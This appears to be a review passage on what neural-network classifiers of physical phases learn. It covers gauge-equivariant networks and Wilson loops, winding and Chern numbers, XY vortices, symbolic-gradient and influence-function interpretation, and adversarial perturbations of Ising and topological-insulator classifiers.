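A network with invariant inputs or equivariant layers is gauge invariant even with random weights, so its invariance is not evidence of learning. Training determines which loops the network uses and how it combines them, but the network's design can limit which loops are available. The layers of Favoni and colleagues cannot build a Polyakov loop from plaquettes, because the center symmetry changes the sign of every Polyakov loop but leaves all plaquettes unchanged. Favoni and colleagues describe a layer that supplies Polyakov loops as additional input, but they did not use it in their experiments. If a phase classifier without this layer relied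 on plaquettes, that would not show whether plaquettes are better for the task than the Polyakov loop.

The training target matters too. Favoni and colleagues trained each network to predict a given loop, so the target determined in advance which loop it should compute. Bellscheidt, Brambilla and colleagues (2026), in *Wilson loops with neural networks*, leave more to the training. They work with SU(3) and want to measure the energy of a quark and an antiquark a fixed distance apart. The two straight spatial sides of the standard rectangular loop are a crude guess at the state of the field between the quarks. Higher-energy states contaminate the measurement until they die out, and by then the signal is weak.

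Bellscheidt and colleagues replace each straight side with the output of an equivariant network. The network's inputs are the straight line and copies of it with one plaquette inserted along it. For a distance of three sites, there are 72 such copies. The network's layers combine these inputs into more complicated paths between the same two endpoints. Mayer-Steudte (2026) points out in *Neural network interpolators for Wilson loops* that the matrices in these layers change with the gauge transformations at both endpoints, where the quarks sit, while those in earlier equivariant layers change with the transformation at a single site.

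The loss needs no labels. It favors combinations of paths for which the loop decays slowly with time, because the state of lowest energy decays most slowly. Training determined the mixture of paths, while the gauge invariance and the time sides of the loop were fixed in advance. Bellscheidt and colleagues could also trace the trained network's operations and write out the learned structure in terms of explicit paths. This is more informative than recovering a loop that was the training target, though the result describes a quark pair, not a phase.

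### Gauge-fixed data

Gauge-dependent quantities can also be enough in gauge-fixed data, as the two-link products are in the temporal gauge. The Ising gauge theory on a periodic 16 × 16 lattice gives a more extreme example. There, 255 links connect all 256 sites without forming a closed loop: all the vertical links except the one that closes each column around the lattice, and all the links of the bottom row except the one that closes it. Starting from one site and working outwards, we can choose gauge flips that set all 255 links to +1.

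Of the other 257 links, 32 close around the lattice and record the winding loops. The remaining 225 are horizontal links above the bottom row. In a ground state all of them are +1, so their sum is 225. At infinite temperature they are random, and their sum is typically within about 15 of zero. A threshold on the sum separates the two classes almost perfectly, so logistic regression would solve this task easily, although it can do no better than guessing when the gauge is random. But if we applied a random gauge transformation to a ground state without fixing the gauge again, the same classifier would classify it as infinite-temperature.

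Each of the 225 links forms a closed loop with links that are fixed to +1. The loop is one plaquette wide and reaches down to the bottom row, so a link h rows above that row has the value of a 1 × h Wilson loop. In terms of the original data, the classifier adds up 225 Wilson loops, so it does not show that single links distinguish the phases. More generally, if the gauge-fixing rule always selects the same representative of an orbit, any function of that representative is a gauge-invariant function of the original configuration. The classifier respects the symmetry only in combination with the gauge fixing, so anyone who interprets its weights has to include the gauge fixing in the formula.

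When the links carry matrices, a gauge-fixing rule may not select a unique representative of each orbit. Physicists who study quark pairs often use the Coulomb gauge, which lets them omit the spatial sides of the Wilson loop and multiply only the two lines in time. A computer reaches this gauge by stepwise numerical adjustment, and one orbit can contain several configurations that satisfy the gauge condition. Bellscheidt and colleagues therefore advise using the same algorithm, tolerances and stopping conditions for every configuration, because different settings implicitly select somewhat different combinations of paths. Their network does as well as the Coulomb-gauge method over a wide range of distances, without fixing a gauge.

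The same precaution would matter for a phase classifier. If gauge fixing stops earlier or ends in a different kind of solution for snapshots from one phase, the network could recognise the phase from these differences. Its accuracy on data prepared in the same way would not reveal the problem. One could test for it by applying a random gauge transformation to each snapshot, fixing the gauge again with different settings, and checking whether the output changes.

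## What do networks learn about topological phases without a local order parameter?

Some insulators have phases that no local order parameter can distinguish. These phases differ in an integer called a topological invariant. The invariant stays the same when the material changes gradually, as long as the change preserves the material's symmetries and an energy gap separates the filled electron states from the empty ones. It can change only where the gap closes, which is where the material passes from one phase to another.

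### Winding numbers

The simplest topological invariant is the winding number of a one-dimensional crystal. The crystal's Hamiltonian splits into a separate small matrix for each momentum k, and k is periodic, so k = 0 and k = 2π are the same momentum. For a chain with chiral symmetry and two sites per repeating unit, this matrix is determined by two numbers, h_x(k) and h_y(k), which we can draw as an arrow in a plane. The arrow's length is half the energy gap at k, so it is never zero in an insulator. As k runs from 0 to 2π, the arrow returns to its starting direction, so it makes a whole number of turns. This number is the winding number w, with anticlockwise turns counted as positive.

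In the Su–Schrieffer–Heeger (SSH) chain, electrons hop with strength t within a unit cell and t′ between cells, and the arrow at momentum k is (t + t′ cos k, t′ sin k). Its tip traces a circle of radius t′ around the point (t, 0). The winding number w is 1 when t′ > t, because the circle then encloses the origin, and 0 when t′ < t.

On a grid of momenta, the formula is

w = (1/2π) Σ Δθ

where Δθ is the change in the arrow's direction from one momentum to the next, shifted by a multiple of 2π into the range from −π to π. The shift is essential. Without it the changes would always add up to zero, because the arrow ends where it began.

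Zhang, Shen and Zhai (2017), in *Machine Learning Topological Invariants with Neural Networks*, trained networks to predict w from the arrows at 33 momenta, all rescaled to length 1. After training on 100,000 SSH chains, even a linear model was almost always right on new SSH chains, but its accuracy fell to about 50% on other chains with w = 0 or 1. The model had learned a shortcut. At k = π the SSH arrow is (t − t′, 0), which points right if w = 0 and left if w = 1, so a single input number gives the answer.

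They then trained on chains whose arrows were random sums of sines and cosines, with winding numbers from −2 to 2. A small convolutional network now did much better than a fully connected one with 13 times as many parameters:

| Test data | Fully connected | Convolutional |
|---|---|---|
| w from −2 to 2 | 82.2% | 99.6% |
| Arrow winds, then unwinds (w = 0) | 99.1% | 100.0% |
| w = ±3, absent from training | 22.8% | 98.2% |
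| w = ±4, absent from training | 1.4% | 99.3% |

To see how the convolutional network did this, Zhang, Shen and Zhai examined its second layer, which receives input from only two neighbouring arrows at a time. They gave it arrows at angles φ and φ + Δφ and plotted its output for all values of both angles. The output hardly depended on φ and was linear in Δφ, with a jump at half a turn, like the shifted difference in the formula. This evidence is unusually complete because the layer's output can depend only on these two angles. The result also explains the network's success with larger winding numbers, since the later layers only have to add up more of the same local contributions.

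A penalty on large weights, which helped Kim and Kim's Ising networks, made this network worse at predicting winding numbers absent from the training data. The penalty helped only when the researchers deliberately corrupted 4% of the labels. *Machine learning topological invariants of non-Hermitian systems* (2020) reports similar extrapolation in models with complex energies, where a convolutional network correctly predicted winding numbers of ±4 and ±5 that were absent from its training data.

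Shortcuts also exist when the input is electron states instead of the Hamiltonian. *Why is topology hard to learn?* (Oriekhov, Bergkamp and colleagues, 2025) shows that in the SSH chain, almost any single amplitude of a wavefunction rises or falls steadily with the ratio of the two hopping strengths. One amplitude is therefore enough to tell the phases apart, but this rule fails when the hopping strengths become even slightly irregular, whereas the true winding number tolerates such disorder.

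Oriekhov and colleagues built a network that can express the winding number exactly, using a formula for wavefunctions in position space. A fixed first layer multiplies pairs of amplitudes, and one trainable layer adds up the products. When training started close to the correct weights, the network was about four orders of magnitude more precise than an ordinary one. When training started further away, only some of the weights reached the values the formula requires and the rest settled at a constant offset from them, so training may not recover the exact formula even when the network can express it.

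### The free phase of an electron state

In two dimensions, the corresponding invariant is the Chern number, and its definition involves a gauge symmetry. At each momentum k, the electrons in a filled band have a state u(k), a vector of complex numbers. Multiplying this vector by a phase factor e^(iφ(k)) changes nothing measurable, and we can choose φ independently at each momentum. This multiplies the overlap of the states at two neighbouring momenta, ⟨u₁|u₂⟩, by e^(i(φ₂ − φ₁)). Overlaps therefore behave like the link variables of a lattice gauge theory, on a lattice of momenta instead of positions.

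As in any gauge theory, closed loops remove the redundancy. Around a small square of four momenta, the product is

⟨u₁|u₂⟩⟨u₂|u₃⟩⟨u₃|u₄⟩⟨u₄|u₁⟩

Each state occurs once on the left of an overlap and once on the right, so its phase factor cancels. The phase F of this product, taken between −π and π, is the Berry curvature of the square (multiplied by the square's area). The Chern number is the sum over all squares:

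C = (1/2π) Σ F

C is a whole number because momentum is periodic in both directions. This means each overlap belongs to two squares, which include it in opposite directions, so its phase cancels in the product over all the squares. The F's must therefore add up to a multiple of 2π. C gives the Hall conductance, the sideways current per unit voltage, in units of e²/h.

*Deep Learning Topological Invariants of Band Insulators* (Sun, Yi and colleagues, 2018) trained a convolutional network to predict Chern numbers for two-band models with one filled band. In these models, the Hamiltonian at each momentum can be represented by a three-dimensional unit vector, and the Chern number counts how many times these vectors cover the sphere. The network received the vectors on a grid of 8 × 8 squares. Because the input was the Hamiltonian rather than its eigenstates, it contained no arbitrary phases,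 and the network had no gauge symmetry to learn.

The 10,000 training examples had Chern numbers from −2 to 2. The network classified 92% of new examples in this range correctly, and about 85% of those with Chern numbers of ±3 and ±4. Its last convolutional layer produced three maps of momentum space. For a test Hamiltonian, one map resembled the positive part of the Berry curvature, another the negative part, and the third was nearly blank. Two maps are necessary because the layer's units can only output positive numbers. Sun and colleagues conclude that the network computes local curvatures and adds them. Its success with Chern numbers absent from the training data supports this, but the maps' visual resemblance to the curvature is weaker evidence than a plot of a layer's complete response.

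They also studied chains with four bands, where the input at each momentum is a 2 × 2 unitary matrix. The winding number depends only on the phase of the matrix's determinant, and the network learned to ignore the rest of the matrix. Each unit in one hidden layer responded to a limited range of values of this phase, and each unit in a later layer responded to a limited range of changes in the phase between neighbouring momenta.

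### Several filled bands

With N filled bands, any N × N unitary matrix can mix the filled states at a given momentum without changing the physics, so the overlaps between neighbouring momenta form N × N matrices. The Berry curvature of a square is the phase of det W, where W is the product of the four overlap matrices around it.

Huang, Balabanov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Chern Numbers of Topological Insulators with Gauge Equivariant Neural Networks*, adapted the equivariant layers of Favoni and colleagues to this problem. Their best network multiplies matrices that belong to the same square, takes traces, and adds up the results over all squares. They generated random unitary links on a 5 × 5 grid instead of simulating materials, and obtained these accuracies:

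| Number of filled bands | Chern numbers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| 4 | 95.9% |
| 5 | 94.0% |
| 6 | 93.8% |
| 7 | 91.7% |
| 8 | 52.5% |

Huang and colleagues argue that ordinary networks fail with several bands because of the gauge symmetry. Part of their evidence is a simpler test in which ordinary networks calculated determinants of real 4 × 4 matrices. The average relative error was 1.02, slightly worse than always answering zero. But this test involves no gauge transformations of the data, so it shows only that determinants are hard for such networks. That difficulty could also explain much of the failure with Chern numbers.

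Their most informative experiment used only training examples with Chern number C = 0. A network can fit these by always returning zero, so they added a loss term that penalizes giving the same output for every square. After this training, the output on other examples was C times a constant. After they determined this constant from examples with non-zero C, the accuracy for four bands was 94.1%.

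The network's design helps explain why such data are enough. The output is a sum of a function g(W) over the squares, and it has to vanish whenever the phases F add up to zero. Moving a little phase from one square to another leaves the total phase unchanged, so g must fall at the first square by as much as it rises at the second. This can hold for all phases only if g is proportional to F. The constant of proportionality is still free, so it had to be determined separately. Plots confirmed that, after rescaling, the network's local outputs agreed well with the true local values.

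### Reading a threshold from the weights

The networks above learned from labels that gave the invariant itself. Zhang, Ginsparg and Kim trained a classifier on Chern insulators with only two labels, "topological" and "trivial". They simulated electrons on a 12 × 12 lattice. As the parameter κ increases from 0 to 1, their model changes from separate ladders to an insulator with Chern number C = 1, with the transition at κ = 0.5.

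Their inputs came from a formula for the Chern number in position space:

C = (1/N) Σ 4πi P_jk P_kl P_lj S_jkl

Here P_jk is the correlation between an electron's presence at sites j and k, N is the number of sites, and S_jkl is the area of triangle jkl, signed by its orientation. A single correlation changes if we redefine the phase of the electron states at a site, but the product of the three correlations around a triangle does not. The network received these products for small triangles at every site. Each correlation was a noisy value from a single Monte Carlo step, and the three in a product came from different steps.

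The network had one hidden layer and trained only on samples from κ = 0.1 and κ = 1.0. Its output, averaged over 500 samples at each κ, correctly located the transition at κ = 0.5. This is not strong evidence of what the network computed, because the midpoint between the two training values is 0.55, and a quantity that grew with κ could have crossed its threshold near there. The network could have used such a quantity, since the smallest triangles contain a diagonal link and the model's diagonal hopping is proportional to κ.

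The weights are more revealing. After training, the connections to the output were often concentrated on a single hidden unit. That unit gave appreciable weight only to the imaginary parts of the products for the smallest triangles, and nearly equal weight to all four triangles at every site. Its input is therefore a constant plus a multiple of the sum A of these imaginary parts. With the values that Zhang, Ginsparg and Kim read from the network, the condition for "topological" is

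−4.84 × max(−0.208 A + 3.73, 0) + 9.03 > 0

The maximum must be smaller than 9.03/4.84 = 1.87, so A must exceed (3.73 − 1.87)/0.208, or about 9.0. The smallest triangles have area ½, so their contribution to the Chern number is (4π/144) × A/2 in magnitude. The threshold on this contribution is therefore 0.39, which the paper rounds to 0.4. So the network estimates the Chern number from its shortest-range terms and classifies the sample as topological if the estimate is above 0.4.

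The researchers had chosen the inputs from the known formula, so the network did not discover gauge invariance or the triangles. Training did select the imaginary parts over the real ones and the smallest triangles over larger ones. It also made the weights nearly equal across the lattice, although a fully connected network does not require this.

The same approach gave no formula for a second material, the Z₂ topological insulator. In its simplest form, this material has spin-up electrons with C = 1 and spin-down electrons with C = −1, so its total Chern number is zero. In general, a coupling called the Rashba term mixes the two spins, and only an invariant with two possible values remains. Physicists can calculate this invariant from an integral over momentum space, but they have no general formula for it in position space.

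Zhang, Ginsparg and Kim gave the network triangle products multiplied by a component of the spin at one corner. They trained it at selected points of the Kane–Mele model, the standard model of the Z₂ insulator, and it reproduced the exact phase diagram as the Rashba term and a second parameter varied. This time all the hidden units contributed substantially to the output. The network computed a non-linear function of its inputs that the researchers could not reduce to a formula, though a formula would have been new for this insulator. They could interpret the Chern insulator network because its inputs were already the terms of the answer, and a weighted sum was enough.

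### Vortices in the XY model

Physicists explain the XY model's transition by topological defects, and its snapshots are labeled by temperature, like those of the Ising model. One can find the defects by adding up the changes in spin direction around a plaquette of four spins, with each change shifted into the range from −π to π. The sum is 2π for a vortex, −2π for an antivortex and 0 otherwise, so it measures the winding number of the four spins. Vortices and antivortices form bound pairs below the transition at T = 0.893 and separate above it.

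In *Machine learning vortices at the Kosterlitz-Thouless transition*, Beach, Golubeva and Melko (2017) asked whether a network would find vortices by itself. They trained a convolutional network on the raw spin angles of lattices 8 to 64 sites wide. It classified the snapshots well, but its estimate of the transition temperature showed no clear trend with lattice size. When they gave it a map of the vortices instead, the estimate approached the correct value roughly as theory predicts.

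They infer that the network trained on raw spins used the magnetization. In an infinite XY model, the magnetization is zero at any temperature above zero, but on small lattices it is sizeable at low temperature. On the largest lattice, the network trained with learning by confusion also reached over 98.5% accuracy for every trial temperature below the transition, which a threshold on the magnetization could explain.

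The energy could explain these results just as well. Arnold and Schäfer calculated the best classifier for a 60 × 60 lattice, and it depends only on the energy. At low temperatures, the energies of snapshots from different temperatures hardly overlap, so this classifier can distinguish almost any two of them. Its accuracy curve is similar in shape to the one Beach and colleagues found. Suchsland and Wessel's convolutional network for this model also computed something close to the energy. The experiment therefore makes it unlikely that the network relied on vortices, but it does not show which simpler quantity the network used.

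Beach and colleagues next designed a network that could compute vortices exactly. Its first layer takes differences between neighbouring angles, a fixed function shifts them into the right range, and another layer adds them around each plaquette. Further layers classify the resulting map. They compared three versions on lattices up to 72 sites wide:

- With the vortex weights fixed, the network had the highest loss on lattices narrower than 16 sites but the lowest on those wider than about 32.
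- When training started from the vortex weights but could change them, the network abandoned vortices on small lattices and kept them on lattices at least 32 sites wide.
- With random starting weights, the network did not learn to detect vortices on any lattice.

On large lattices, training thus did not find vortex detection, though it can preserve it in a network that already has it. Beach and colleagues suggest that the fixed network's lower loss on these lattices may simply reflect its smaller number of trainable weights. Despite this lower loss, a classifier based on vortices is not optimal, as Arnold and Schäfer confirm. A map of vortices omits the small differences in angle between neighbouring spins, which contribute to the energy and so carry information about the temperature.

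The winding-number network did learn shifted angle differences from random starting weights, in a task that looks much the same. The labels probably explain much of the difference. The winding number has no simple substitute when the Hamiltonians are varied enough, but the network did use one when it was trained only on SSH chains. For XY snapshots labelled by temperature, the energy predicts the label better than vortices do.

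### Strings of operators in experimental data

All the data so far came from calculations. Sadoune, Pogorelov and colleagues (2024) used measurements from quantum computers in *Learning symmetry-protected topological order from trapped-ion experiments* (published in *Quantum* in 2026). They prepared chains of qubits in states that depend on a parameter g. The states are trivial for g > 0 and have symmetry-protected topological order for g < 0. This order is distinct from the trivial phase only as long as certain symmetries hold. A string order parameter, the average of a product of operators along the chain, detects the order by staying non-zero however long the product becomes.

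The classifier was a support vector machine, not a neural network. Its decision is a weighted sum of products of the qubit operators X, Y and Z on r different sites. Ponte and Melko's work on the Ising gauge theory also used a weighted sum of products. Sadoune and colleagues measured five qubits in all 243 combinations of the three measurement directions, 500 times each, at 21 values of g. They trained a classifier on each pair of g values and took a failure to separate the two data sets as a sign that both belonged to the same phase. This grouped the data into the two correct phases without phase labels.

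To find what characterizes each phase, the researchers pooled its data and trained the classifier to distinguish them from random measurements. In the trivial phase, the average of X on single sites was enough. In the topological phase, single operators and pairs did not usefully distinguish the data. The important products of three operators were Z₁X₂Z₃ and its copies along the chain, and those of four and five operators were combinations of these overlapping triples, such as Z₁Y₂X₃Y₄Z₅. A similar experiment with three-level systems gave the same leading products on two different machines, although on one of them they had to discard 14% to 22% of the measurements as invalid.

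The string order parameter has the form ZYX…XYZ, with any number of X's in the middle. On five qubits, the classifier could find only the shortest of these strings, and the researchers extended the pattern to arbitrary length themselves. They could recognise the result because the strings already appeared in the literature on these phases.

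## What shows that a network has learned a particular observable?

Physicists have supported claims about what a network computes with plots, trained weights, fitted formulas and altered snapshots. To compare this evidence, one has to know exactly what the claim means. Wetzel (2024), in *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Classifiers with Symbolic Gradients*, gives a definition. A network encodes a quantity Q if its log-odds ξ are an invertible function φ of Q:

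ξ(x) = φ(Q(x)) for every snapshot x

Either Q or the log-odds can then be calculated from the other, so two snapshots must have the same log-odds if and only if they have the same Q.

This definition determines Q only up to an invertible function. A network with ξ = 5|m| − 2 and one with ξ = 20m² − 3 both encode |m|, because |m| and m² determine each other. Neither network encodes m, since changing the sign of m leaves the log-odds unchanged. Every network trivially encodes its own log-odds, so saying that a network encodes Q is informative only if Q is simple, such as a quantity with a short formula.

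There is a test that does not require knowing φ. By the chain rule,

∇ξ = φ′(Q) ∇Q

where the gradient ∇ lists the derivatives with respect to all the inputs. If the network encodes Q, the two gradients are therefore parallel at every point. Wetzel also argues the converse, that parallel gradients imply an invertible φ, by integrating the gradients along a path. The proof assumes that the ratio of the two gradients depends only on Q, which can fail if the snapshots with a given Q form separate groups. For example, let Q = m², and let ξ be m² for negative m and 2m² for positive m. The gradients are parallel everywhere, but ξ is 0.25 at m = −0.5 and 0.5 at m = 0.5. For a magnet, one should therefore also compare the outputs for a snapshot and its reversed copy.

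Gradients suit link matrices, whose entries vary continuously, but not Ising spins, because functions such as s and s³ agree for s = ±1 but have different derivatives there. For spins, we can instead measure how much the log-odds change when a single spin flips. If a network encodes the magnetization, flipping any of the up spins in a snapshot must change the log-odds by the same amount. If it encodes the energy, the change must depend only on how many of the four neighbours agree with the spin.

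### Searching for a formula with the right gradients

Wetzel's method uses gradients to find the observable Q when nobody has a candidate. It removes the final sigmoid from a trained classifier, so that the output is the log-odds, and calculates the gradient of this output at many data points, leaving out those where the classifier is almost certain. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly modifies formulas and keeps the best, then searches for a formula whose gradients point in the same directions. The penalty at each point is 2 − 2 cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two gradients. The method produces a list of formulas, with the longer ones more accurate.

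Wetzel tested the method on seven artificial classification tasks with two to six variables and 10,000 data points each. These are five of the results:

| Rule behind the labels | Formula from the network |
|---|---|
| x₁² + 2x₂² > 1 | x₁² + 2x₂² |
| x₁² + 3x₁x₂ + 2x₂² > 5 | 0.712x₁ + x₂ |
| x₁² + sin(x₂ + x₃) > 1 | x₁² + sin(x₂ + x₃) |
| x₁x₂ / [(x₃ − x₄)² + (x₅ − x₆)²] > 1 | x₁x₂ − (x₃ − x₄)² − (x₅ − x₆)² |
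| x₁x₂ and x₃x₄ both above 1, or both below 1 | x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ |

Squaring and rescaling the formula in the second row gives x₁² + 2.81x₁x₂ + 1.97x₂², which is close to the true rule. Squaring is invertible for positive values, so the two forms count as the same quantity under the definition.

In the fourth row, the method returned a difference instead of a ratio. Wetzel treats this as an approximation to the true formula, but the two rules give the same labels, because the ratio is above 1 whenever the difference is above 0. The labels show only where the boundary between the classes lies, so they cannot determine which of the many quantities with this boundary a network computes.

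In the last task, two products predict the label equally well. A direct search for a formula that reproduces the labels returned x₁x₂ alone, whereas the network had used the sum of both products. A formula that classifies the data correctly therefore may not describe what the network computes. The same problem arises with the magnetization and the energy in the Ising model.

None of the seven tasks used physical data, and a snapshot has hundreds or thousands of inputs instead of six. A search over formulas would probably be practical only after another method had reduced the number of inputs, as Wetzel and Scherzer did by cutting SU(2) snapshots into columns. *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Latent Spaces with Symbolic Gradients* (2024) extends the method to latent spaces, the compressed descriptions inside networks such as autoencoders.

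### What each kind of evidence excludes

Most of the studies of phase classifiers use weaker evidence than a match of gradients. This table lists the main kinds, roughly from weakest to strongest:

| Evidence | What it excludes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A hand-built network that computes Q and classifies well | That Q is insufficient for the task | What a trained network computes |
| A plot of the log-odds against Q | Quantities unrelated to Q | Quantities that change together with Q |
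| The trained weights of a layer | Anything that layer cannot compute with those weights | What later layers do with the result |
| A smaller receptive field with the same accuracy | For the smaller network, anything that does not fit into the patch | What an unrestricted network computes |
| A formula fitted to the log-odds | Other formulas among the terms tried, if they fit worse | Terms left out of the fit, and unusual snapshots |
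| Altered inputs on which candidates disagree | Every candidate that predicts the wrong output | Candidates that predict the same output |

Plots against Q are the most common evidence and the easiest to misread. They usually combine snapshots from many temperatures or couplings, and different quantities can follow the same trend across that range. The SU(2) plot against the Polyakov loop has the same weakness. A plot of snapshots from a single temperature would be more convincing because it removes the shared trend.

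The ranking depends on the number of inputs. Zhang, Shen and Zhai could plot the entire response of a layer that received only two angles, but a plot for a network with 784 inputs can show only a tiny part of its behaviour.

Altered inputs come last in the table because they separate quantities that vary together in ordinary data. For example, the stitched ground states of the Ising gauge theory separated local constraints from extended loops. However, the method requires candidate observables, and the altered snapshots may be so unlike the training data that the network treats them differently.

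### A striped magnet

For the Ising model, a suitable altered input is a snapshot of a 28 × 28 lattice with all spins up in one half and down in the other, which has zero magnetization. Only 56 of the 1,568 neighbouring pairs have opposite spins, all of them across the two straight boundaries between the halves, so the energy is −1,456 in units of J, or −1.857 per site. This is well below the critical value of −1.414, so a network that computes the energy classifies the snapshot as cold, while one that computes |m| classifies it as hot.

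More stripes make the test more informative. If every stripe is w sites wide, the energy per site is −2 + 2/w while the magnetization stays at zero. Reversing randomly chosen spins in an all-up lattice can instead give a strong magnetization with a high energy. Because the spins are independent, the average energy per site is −2m², where m is the resulting magnetization.

| Snapshot | Absolute magnetization | Energy per site | Classified by magnetization | Classified by energy |
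|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two stripes, 14 sites wide | 0 | −1.857 | hot | cold |
| Four stripes, 7 sites wide | 0 | −1.714 | hot | cold |
| Fourteen stripes, 2 sites wide | 0 | −1.000 | hot | hot |
| 10% of spins reversed at random | 0.80 | −1.28 | cold | hot |
| 14.6% of spins reversed at random | 0.71 | −1.00 | cold | hot |

A network could classify the two-stripe snapshot as cold by computing the energy, or by computing the size of the magnetization in each 4 × 4 block and averaging over the blocks. The snapshots with 2-site stripes and with 14.6% reversed spins distinguish these possibilities. They have the same energy, so a network that relies only on the energy must give them the same log-odds. A network that relies on the block magnetization would give them very different log-odds, because the blocks have zero magnetization in the striped snapshot and about 0.7 in the other.

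### Which training data influence a prediction?

Other tools examine a trained network without a candidate observable. Dawid, Huembeli and colleagues (2020), in *Phase Detection with Neural Networks*, used influence functions, which estimate how much the loss on a test example would change if one training example were missing. Retraining the network without each example in turn would take too long, so they approximated the change by

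(1/n) ∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(train)

where n is the number of training examples, the gradients are with respect to the network's weights, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Training examples that strongly help a prediction are, in a sense, those the network treats as similar to the test example.

The data were ground states of particles on a 12-site chain, with each state given as a list of 924 amplitudes. When neighbouring particles repel each other strongly, they settle on every second site and form a charge-density wave. The order parameter is the average difference in density between neighbouring sites. For a test state in this phase, the most helpful training states were those with a similar order parameter. For a test state in the uniform phase, where the order parameter is nearly zero, the training states from that phase were all about equally helpful.

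This pattern alone is weak evidence. All the training states came from a line along which only the repulsion changes, so states with similar order parameters are similar in every other respect too. Dawid and colleagues therefore tested the network on a line with an additional interaction, where the transition occurs at a repulsion of 1.85 instead of 1. The most helpful training states shifted and again had order parameters similar to those of the test states, although their repulsion was different. This rules out repulsion as the network's measure of similarity, but not other properties of the density pattern that change with the order parameter.

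Influence functions were more useful for finding a phase missing from the labels. Dawid and colleagues labelled states along a line through the phase diagram that crossed three phases as either "uniform" or "not uniform". The "not uniform" training states split into two groups with clearly different influence, corresponding to two phases. When they labelled the middle phase together with the uniform one, no such groups appeared and the network seemed to overfit. Whether the method reveals a hidden phase therefore depends on how the labels divide the data.

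*Unsupervised machine learning of topological phase transitions from experimental data* (2021) applied influence functions to measurements, where groups of influential examples can indicate incorrect labels. *Hessian-based toolbox for reliable and interpretable machine learning in physics* (2021) notes that states deep in the charge-density wave phase showed a different pattern than in an earlier paper. Influence functions do not return a formula, so a physicist still has to work out what the influential states have in common.

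### Which filters contribute to a prediction?

Layer-wise relevance propagation works backwards through a network, dividing its output among the units in each layer while keeping the total constant. Blücher, Kades and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Novel Insights in Lattice Field Theory with Explainable Machine Learning*, applied it to a three-dimensional lattice model with a real number φ at each site that interacts with fermions. They trained networks to predict the hopping parameter κ, which controls whether neighbouring values of φ tend to have the same or opposite signs. The model is a ferromagnet at large positive κ, an antiferromagnet at large negative κ, and disordered in between.

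One network received three standard observables as input: the magnetization, the staggered magnetization (with alternating signs) and a correlation function. Each magnetization had high relevance in the phase it characterizes. In the disordered phase, where both magnetizations vanish, the network's predictions were poor.

A convolutional network trained on the raw values of φ did much better there. It had five 2 × 2 × 2 filters, but training switched one of them off. Two filters had nearly uniform weights of opposite sign and computed the magnetization for magnets pointing up and down. Another had alternating weights and computed the staggered magnetization. The remaining filter was the most relevant in the disordered phase, and its weights matched neither pattern.

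Blücher and colleagues used this filter's weights to construct a new observable by hand. It adds two neighbouring values of φ, subtracts the sum of a diagonally displaced pair, takes the absolute value and averages over the lattice. In the disordered phase it changes almost linearly with κ. Adding it to the first network's inputs made that network about as accurate as the convolutional one. This is good evidence that the observable contains the information the first network lacked, but not that the convolutional network computes the observable, because that network keeps the maximum response in each region instead of averaging and the analysis does not cover its further layers.

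Although the formula was new, it probably expressed familiar information. In the model's Boltzmann weight, κ multiplies only the sum of the products of neighbouring φ's, so by the argument used for the Ising energy, this sum is sufficient for predicting κ. The new observable is closely related to this sum because it measures differences between nearby values. Blücher and colleagues note that, in the limit of a very fine lattice, the observable's average carries the same information as the average kinetic energy term.

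### Classifiers that are already formulas

One can train a classifier whose formula is known from the start instead of interpreting a network. *Probing hidden spin order with interpretable machine learning* (Greitemann, Liu and Pollet, 2018) does this for magnets whose spins are arrows in three dimensions. Such magnets can have order that cannot be detected from the average arrow. If the arrows line up along an axis but point either way with equal probability, their average is zero, while products of two components still have non-zero averages. Detecting more complicated patterns requires products of three or more components.

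Their tensorial kernel is a way of supplying these products to a support vector machine. The user chooses a small cluster of spins and a rank n, and the program forms every product of n spin components within the cluster and averages it over the lattice. If φ_μ denotes these averages, the classifier's decision function is

d(x) = Σ C_μν φ_μ φ_ν

The trained coefficients C_μν show which products matter, so one can read the order parameter from them. For a magnet with tetrahedral symmetry, ranks 1 and 2 gave only noise, and rank 3 gave the correct order parameter. An icosahedral magnet needed rank 6. Its order parameter contains the golden ratio, about 1.61803, which the trained coefficients reproduced as 1.61784. For the tetrahedral case, about 300 snapshots were enough to show the pattern, and the temperature used to divide the training data could be wrong by 40% without much harm.

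Greitemann and colleagues knew which orders to expect because they had generated the data with models designed to have them. *Revealing the Phase Diagram of Kitaev Materials by Machine Learning* (2020) later applied the method to a model of magnets in which the interaction between two spins depends on the direction of the bond. According to *Machine-Learned Phase Diagrams of Generalized Kitaev Honeycomb Magnets* (2021), this revealed two previously unknown phases with spatially modulated order. *TetrisCNN for interpretable detection of phases of matter* counts this among the few real discoveries made in physics with machine learning.

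The choice of terms still limits what the method can find. *Human-machine collaboration* (2024) states that the method detects an order only if the user has chosen a suitable rank and cluster size. In the trapped-ion experiments of Sadoune and colleagues, the chosen set of local operators imposes the same kind of limit. The method tests all combinations of the chosen terms, so the user doesn't have to propose a specific candidate. The resulting formula describes the support vector machine exactly, but a neural network trained on the same snapshots might use a different quantity.

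### Small changes that alter the answer

Jiang, Lu and Deng (2019), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Phases of Matter*, searched for the smallest changes that would make a classifier fail. They trained a fully connected network to classify Ising snapshots of 900 spins, and its accuracy exceeded 97%. The network gave one snapshot, with a magnetization of 0.791, a 72% probability of being ferromagnetic. Flipping a single, carefully chosen spin lowered the magnetization only to 0.789, but the network then gave the snapshot a 60% probability of being paramagnetic (disordered).

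Any classifier with a threshold will change its answer for some snapshots when a single spin flips. In this case, the network's output was already close to the threshold, and the flip changed its log-odds by only 1.35. For comparison, the best possible classifier for training temperatures of 1.6 and 2.9 changes its log-odds by 2.24 when a spin flips in an aligned region.

A stronger objection is that the effect depended on the spin's position. Jiang and colleagues calculated each position's contribution to the output and found large differences. The flipped spin had the fourth-largest contribution of the 900, and flips at other positions with large contributions also changed the answer. A network that encodes the magnetization would respond equally to every up spin. This network therefore only approximates the magnetization, as expected from the noisy weights that Suchsland and Wessel found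 in similar networks.

Jiang and colleagues also attacked a convolutional network that recognises phases of a three-dimensional topological insulator. It was about 99% accurate, but after a tiny change to one input it assigned the wrong topological invariant with 98% confidence. A direct calculation confirmed that the true invariant had not changed. This is more serious than the Ising case, because small changes should not affect a topological invariant. Near this input, the network's output depended on something other than the invariant. *Quantum Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) reports the same weakness in classifiers that run on quantum computers.

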